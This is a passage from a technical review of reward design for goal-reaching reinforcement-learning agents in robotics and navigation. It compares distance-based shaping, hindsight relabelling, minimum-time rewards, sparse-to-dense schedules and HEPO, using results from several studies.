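The straight-line potential may have done more harm because it also draws the agent towards the lava, whereas the shortest path goes round it. Lowering the potential on cells next to the lava did not help. On a real robot, where each of these deaths could break the machine, the extra deaths might matter more than the faster learning.

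**Loops that remained unexplained.** On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. In those runs, almost every training episode timed out, and the greedy policy always looped. The other 7 runs ended with success rates of 94 to 100 percent. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 collected by episodes that reached the goal, so the small reward at every step was an obvious possible cause.

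To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turns that small reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 new runs still failed, and the greedy policies looped about as often as before, so the reward at every step can't be the whole explanation. The shift also penalised reaching the goal. On these maps the shortest path is 12 moves long, so the last step lost about 0.92, nearly cancelling the 0.94 earned for arriving in 20 steps. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5 percent of training episodes, compared with 3 before the shift.

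They suggest two other causes but tested neither. The value network may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or running reward normalisation may have given the shaping reward an unsuitable scale. Repeating the 10 runs with a constant divisor would directly test the second.

### The usual reward for point-goal navigation

In point-goal navigation, a robot has to reach a position given as a distance and direction, in a building it sees only through its camera. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained PPO agents on this task with a reward that earlier work had established:

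r = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.0001, plus 2.5 on success

Here d is the geodesic distance in metres. The agent moves forward in steps of 0.25 m and succeeds by choosing to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. On a 10 m route, it earns about 9.8 for progress and another 2.5 for success. The time penalty over the full 500 steps is only 0.05, a fifth of the reward for one forward step along the shortest path.

The success reward matters mainly at the end of an episode. An agent standing next to the goal has almost no progress reward left to earn, but it can still earn 2.5 by stopping in the right place. Without the success reward, it would have almost no reason to use the stop action.

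Song found that the agent failed completely when the reward no longer included the change in distance. The time cost should in principle encourage short routes, but Song argues that the agent's value estimates are too inaccurate for this to work over long stretches. A simpler explanation is that, without the distance term, the reward is almost sparse, so an untrained agent has very little to learn from.

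The result does not apply to every navigation task. Maia's object-searching agents did slightly better on average without a progress reward, but worse on the longest routes. Song's agents knew the direction of the goal at every step, so they could easily relate progress towards it to what they observed. Maia's agents had to find the object first, so a progress reward based on its hidden position could look almost random to them.

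A progress reward does not guarantee an efficient route either. The photograph-guided robots in *Think before Go* also receive a reward for geodesic progress. According to the paper, this leaves them "prone to short-range oscillations and backtracking", because the reward does not explicitly penalise wasted movement.

However, going back and forth earns nothing under this reward and incurs a penalty of 0.01 per step, so it is not a loophole like the one the bicycle agent exploited. A likelier cause, which the paper gives elsewhere, is that the agent sees few useful clues when the target is in another room and wanders.

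Its remedy is to penalise the agent for path length and for going back to places it has just left. The table shows the results on the Gibson test buildings. Path efficiency is the success rate weighted by how short the agent's routes were.

| Added penalty | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.36% | 66.21% |
| Returning | 91.62% | 70.62% |
| Path length | 91.43% | 68.13% |
| Both | 94.00% | 71.15% |

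Used alone, each penalty made routes more efficient but lowered success by almost two points. Together they raised success by only 0.64 points, so wandering mostly wasted steps rather than preventing the agent from finishing. The path-length penalty needs a carefully chosen weight, because at a weight of 1, a 0.25 m step along the shortest path would earn 0.25 for progress and lose 0.25 for distance travelled, cancelling the guidance entirely.

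### Measuring progress from the start and giving bonuses once

A progress reward in metres gives longer routes a larger total. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, avoid this in a benchmark where a simulated humanoid has to place a ladder, climb it, replace a light bulb and throw the old one away. For most of the objects the robot has to move, they define progress as

Φ = (starting distance − current distance) / starting distance

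and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Each step earns the change in Φ. Moving an object all the way to its target is then worth 1 wherever it started, so a lucky starting layout can't produce a higher score.

Dividing by the starting distance also changes how much each metre counts. If a corridor agent starts 10 m from the goal, a 0.1 m step earns 0.01, but if it starts 1 m away, the same step earns 0.1. Because of the limit at 0, an agent can take a detour beyond its starting distance without further penalty, but it gets no guidance until it comes back within that distance.

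The formula fails when the starting distance is close to 0. This happens when the robot has to remove the old bulb, which starts in its socket. For this step, Bushuyeu and colleagues measure how far the bulb has moved from the socket and give full credit at 0.10 m.

The robot receives each completion bonus only on the first step at which it meets the condition. Without this limit, it could keep collecting the bonus for inserting the new bulb, because the bulb stays in place once screwed in. That bonus is 5, and an episode can last 72,000 steps, so an early insertion could earn up to 360,000, while a perfect run under the actual rules earns at most 55. The robot would do best by inserting the new bulb and then letting time run out without disposing of the old one.

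For a separate climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues instead use a new-best reward based on the robot's height. If the robot falls, it keeps the reward for the climb but receives a separate penalty, and the episode ends.

A new-best reward would work badly for disposing of the old bulb. A robot could carry the bulb almost to the crate, drop it and keep nearly all the credit. With the ordinary progress reward, the robot loses that credit if the bulb ends up far from the crate. A new-best reward suits tasks where a setback ends the episode or has its own penalty. When the final position matters most, a reward that counts movement in both directions is safer.

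These rules are carefully reasoned, but there is no evidence yet on how well agents learn from them. Bushuyeu and colleagues tested three automatic baselines: a robot that held its pose, one that moved at random, and a general-purpose model without extra training. None was trained with this reward, and none completed any of the benchmark's twelve subtasks.

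## Training with less distance reward or none

A progress reward only works if the designer has a good measure of distance. Without one, the designer can rely less on distance or not use it at all. This brings back the problem that an untrained agent may never reach the goal by chance. Hindsight relabelling and minimum-time rewards do without the distance reward, while sparse-to-dense schedules and a method called HEPO keep it but limit its influence.

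### Treating the place reached as the goal

Hindsight relabelling trains the agent on a failed attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced the best-known version. Each step earns −1 if it ends away from the goal and 0 if it ends there. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run an attempt and store every step along with the goal the agent was aiming for.
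2. Pick one or more places that the agent actually reached during the attempt.
3. Store the same steps again with each of those places as the goal, and recalculate the rewards.
4. Train on a random sample of the original and relabelled steps.

A corridor agent that moves at random for 500 steps ends about 1.8 m from the closed end on average. Suppose the agent aims for the goal and ends 2 m from its starting point. In the original copy every reward is −1, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. In the relabelled copy the goal is the 2 m mark and the last step earns 0, so the agent learns how to walk 2 m. Once it can walk that far on purpose, its next attempts end further along, and so do the relabelled goals.

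The method has three requirements. The policy must take the goal as an input, so that what it learns about one goal can carry over to another. The code must identify which goal a state achieves and recalculate the reward. The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. PPO is on-policy, because its updates rely on the current policy having produced the data while pursuing the stated goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization* (Crowder, McKenzie and Trappett, 2024) reports that relabelling can speed up PPO anyway.

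Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. They used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, with five seeds. DDPG solved none of the tasks on its own, but solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling. The best version added four or eight copies of each step, each relabelled with a place the agent reached later in the same attempt. With more copies, results got worse because too little of the data concerned the real goals.

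Relabelling also helped when the goal was the same in every episode, but the agent learned faster when the goals varied. Training on several goals is therefore worthwhile even if only one matters.

### What the 2017 test of distance rewards found

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with several distance rewards. Some used the current distance between object and target, and others used the change in that distance. They tried both types with plain and squared distances. DDPG did not solve any task with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling.

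Sparse rewards did better than distance rewards only when combined with relabelling. Without relabelling, the agent failed with both. The result therefore doesn't show that sparse rewards are better in general, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they are.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. The distance reward differs from the success condition, which depends only on whether the object is close enough at the end. It also penalises clumsy early attempts, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all. With a squared distance, this can happen even if a random shove is equally likely to move the box closer to the target or further away. If the box is 0.20 m from the target and a shove moves it 0.05 m either way, the average squared distance rises from 0.0400 to 0.0425, so an agent that can't yet control the box gets a higher average reward by leaving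 it alone.

Rescaling the distances to the same range as the sparse rewards did not help either, so the size of the rewards was probably not the main problem.

Later results were less extreme. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran DDPG on revised versions of the arm tasks and on new tasks with a robot hand. With relabelling, the agent could learn from distance rewards, although it still did best with sparse ones. Without relabelling, it usually learned more easily from distance rewards than from sparse ones. The tasks and the training set-up had both changed, so it is unclear why distance rewards now worked.

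Plappert and colleagues think sparse rewards suit relabelling because the value network only has to separate success from failure. With a distance reward, it has to predict a complicated function of positions and angles. A distance reward also favours moving the object directly towards its target, although getting a good grip first may be better.

### Where relabelling falls short

Relabelling can't help much if the agent never gets near the real goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start. This may partly explain why relabelling did poorly in Trott and colleagues' mazes.

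Random outcomes can also make hindsight experience replay overrate an action. Plappert and colleagues give the example of an action that sends the agent to a random place and ends the episode. In hindsight this action always looks perfect, because the place where the agent landed is treated as its goal. They had not seen this problem in practice.

Researchers have begun to relabel failed attempts by language-model agents, and *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes two such methods. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) argues that relabelling is limited for long tasks on websites because it assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Success on a website may also depend on what the agent did several pages earlier.

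### A penalty for every step until arrival

A minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. It needs no distance measure and penalises hovering. With γ = 0.99, hovering indefinitely 0.3 m from the goal in the corridor gives a discounted return of −100, while finishing on the next step gives −1. The penalty is the same everywhere, so a wall can't create a local maximum in the reward.

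The agent can still get a higher return by crashing. Walking the whole corridor gives a return of −63, but crashing on the first step gives −1, so the crash penalty has to exceed about 62. Vasan and colleagues avoid a similar problem with time-outs by moving the robot to a new starting position when time runs out, while keeping the same goal and continuing the step count. They also add a penalty for the time the reset takes. If an agent times out three times after 100 steps, is penalised 20 for each reset and then arrives in 25 steps, its return is −385. A designer could treat crashes the same way, so that crashing no longer ends the task.

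In the simulated arm tasks, the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the alternatives on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version they also scored higher on the distance reward, although they had not been trained on it. But the comparison changed more than the reward, because only the minimum-time episodes ended when the arm reached the target, and only they required it to be almost at rest on arrival.

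### When an untrained agent succeeds often enough

The agent can't learn from a minimum-time reward until it has reached the goal a few times by chance. From their simulations, Vasan and colleagues estimate that an untrained policy should reach the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. They used soft actor-critic, which stores the last 100,000 steps and trains on random batches of 256. At that rate, about 50 of the stored steps are arrivals at the goal, and roughly one batch in eight contains one. PPO discards its data after each round, so its threshold may differ.

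The corridor fails this test. Without a time limit, a random agent that starts at the closed end reaches the goal about twice in 20,000 steps. With a limit of 500 steps, fewer than one attempt in 40,000 succeeds. If each attempt starts 1 m from the goal, the agent reaches it about 60 times in 20,000 steps. Training could therefore start near the goal and move the starting point back as the agent improves. In a related approach, which Vasan and colleagues demonstrate on two robot arms, the region that counts as success shrinks during training.

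The time limit also needs tuning. A long limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but can also leave it stuck somewhere useless. Vasan and colleagues therefore suggest treating the limit as a training setting instead of a fixed part of the task. They chose limits this way for four real robots that learned from camera images.

| Robot and task | Time limit (steps) | Arrivals in 20,000 untrained steps | Training steps |
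|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: move its camera to a bean bag | 75 / 150 / 750 | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm: move its fingertip to a red spot on a screen | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green sticky note | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 300 | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four learned their tasks, with five runs each. Training took about one to four and a half hours of robot time, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on the target longer than policies trained with a reward for keeping the target large and central in the image.

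These results fit the rule of 10 arrivals, but Vasan and colleagues did not report training a robot that fell below that threshold, so the rule is untested there. A flat penalty probably fails when chance successes are too rare, for the same reason that the bonus-only reward failed in Selder and colleagues' button task. When chance successes are common, the agent may not need a distance reward, as with the unshaped agents in the SimpleCrossing grid world.

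Some agents can learn without any early successes. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one difficult goal and no reward. The agent learned to predict which states tend to follow each action, then chose actions that seemed to lead towards the goal state. They tested it on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 75 million steps on each arm task or 40 million steps in the maze. The agent first succeeded after 3,197 to 15,895 attempts, depending on the task, and outperformed methods that used distance-like rewards. They can't fully explain why it explores so well. The rule of 10 arrivals therefore applies to ordinary algorithms with a minimum-time reward, but not to every method that learns without a distance reward.

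### Adding the distance reward later

A sparse-to-dense schedule starts with only the reward for success and adds a distance reward later, so the agent can explore before the distance reward draws it towards one route. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared this order with the reverse and with using either reward throughout. They used potential-based shaping as the distance reward, so the best policy stayed the same when the reward changed.

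They tried switching about one twelfth, one sixth and one quarter of the way through training, with at least six runs per setting. The table lists the scores from the earliest switch to the latest. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Sparse only | Distance throughout | Sparse, then distance | Distance, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 / 63.4 / 168.9 | 140.8 / 130.6 / 142.4 |
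| Cart with a pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 14.6 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 0.4 / 1.0 |
| UR5 robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 94.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 / 21.9 / 25.8 | 16.1 / 17.2 / 17.6 |

The best sparse-to-dense version beat the other agents on every task, but it was picked from three switching times, while the sparse-only and distance-only agents had one version each. On the robot arm, two of the three switching times did no better than using the distance reward throughout. On the lunar lander, the middle switching time did much worse than the other two, and its results varied widely between runs. The playroom maze is the most convincing case in the table because all three switching times beat the distance reward.

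Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is within the first third of training. But the latest switch they tried came after about a quarter of training, so they did not test whether switching later would work better.

They also suggest that the schedule leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the trained network do less harm. But on the robot arm, the sparse-only agent had a much flatter minimum than the best sparse-to-dense agent and still scored 0, so flatness alone can't explain the gain. Wider exploration is a simpler explanation. In the playroom maze, agents that started with sparse rewards took more varied routes, while those with a distance reward headed more directly for the goal.

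Distance-then-sparse failed completely on the robot arm, which suggests that simply switching off the distance reward once the agent seems competent is risky. One possible cause is that the correct value of every state changes when the distance reward stops. The published algorithm also stores each reward when it is received, so after the switch the agent trains on a mixture of old and new rewards. Recalculating the stored rewards at the switch would avoid this mixture, whether the change is from distance to sparse rewards or the reverse.

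### Requiring the agent to beat the distance reward

HEPO, short for Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization, keeps the distance reward but gives the task reward more weight whenever the agent does badly at the task. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, describe the method, which they first presented in 2024. It trains two policies. One learns only from the heuristic reward, meaning the designer's helpful extra terms, such as closeness. The main policy π learns from both rewards, under the condition that it does at least as well on the task as the heuristic policy π_H:

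maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the expected return from the task reward and H the expected return from the heuristic reward. In practice, HEPO enforces the condition through a weight α, which is never negative. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect half the attempts with each policy.
2. Train the heuristic policy on the heuristic reward h, using all the attempts.
3. Train the main policy on (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward, using the same attempts.
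4. Raise α if the main policy does worse on the task than the heuristic policy, and lower it if it does better.

In the corridor with the heuristic reward e^(−d) and a task reward of 10 for arriving, hovering at 0.3 m is worth 74, so finishing becomes the better choice once α is above about 6.3. But α only rises while the heuristic policy does better on the task. If both policies hover without ever arriving, both have a task return of 0, so the condition holds and α doesn't change. HEPO can therefore correct a reward that leads to some successes, but it may not correct one that leads to none.

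Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested it with PPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone gets 1, then averaged the middle half of the runs.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards added together | 0.84 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
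| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62 percent chance of beating the heuristic reward alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. Shaping scored very low, but the test used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. That works if the heuristic reward is −d, which is a reasonable score for a state. If the heuristic reward is already a progress reward of 0.1 per step, shaping turns it into 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1, or −0.001, and the guidance disappears. The low score is therefore good evidence against converting any complicated reward into a potential, but weak evidence against a potential based on the shortest path.

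In a second test, twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO scored 0.94, the heuristic reward alone 0.44 and shaping 0. HEPO did clearly better with nine of the rewards, and every method scored 0 with the other three. Two of those three rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet because their distance term had the wrong sign.

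HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It also trains two networks, and Lee, Hong and Agrawal expect the memory this requires to be a problem for large language models. Training two networks doesn't increase the number of attempts, because the two policies share their data.

### Choosing among the four

None of these studies compares all four methods on the same task, so the choice depends mostly on what the designer has available and where the agent stalls.

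| Method | What it needs | Stall it addresses | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling | A policy that takes the goal as input, rewards the code can recalculate, and usually an off-policy algorithm | Hovering for reward; traps created by a distance reward | The agent's attempts never get near the real goals |
| Minimum-time reward | About 10 chance arrivals in 20,000 steps, and resets after time-outs | Hovering for reward; a reward that is too flat near the goal | Chance arrivals are too rare, or crashing is a cheap way out |
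| Sparse-to-dense schedule | A distance measure, with a map if there are walls, and extra runs to find the switching time | An agent that settles on a poor route early in training | The distance reward leads into a dead end after the switch |
| HEPO | A separate task reward and a second policy to train | Hovering caused by badly weighted reward terms | The heuristic reward never leads to success |

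The quickest first step is to run the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. If it does so at least 10 times, a minimum-time reward is the simplest option. If not, changing the time limit, enlarging the success radius or starting closer to the goal may raise the count to 10.

If the count stays low and the task allows many different goals, hindsight relabelling is worth trying next. When walls are the problem and a map is available, a shortest-path reward is usually more direct than any of these four methods. Without a map, Sibling Rivalry is another option for agents that keep returning to the same dead end. HEPO makes most sense for a reward with many terms that already produces some successes, especially if the designer would otherwise spend weeks adjusting the weights.
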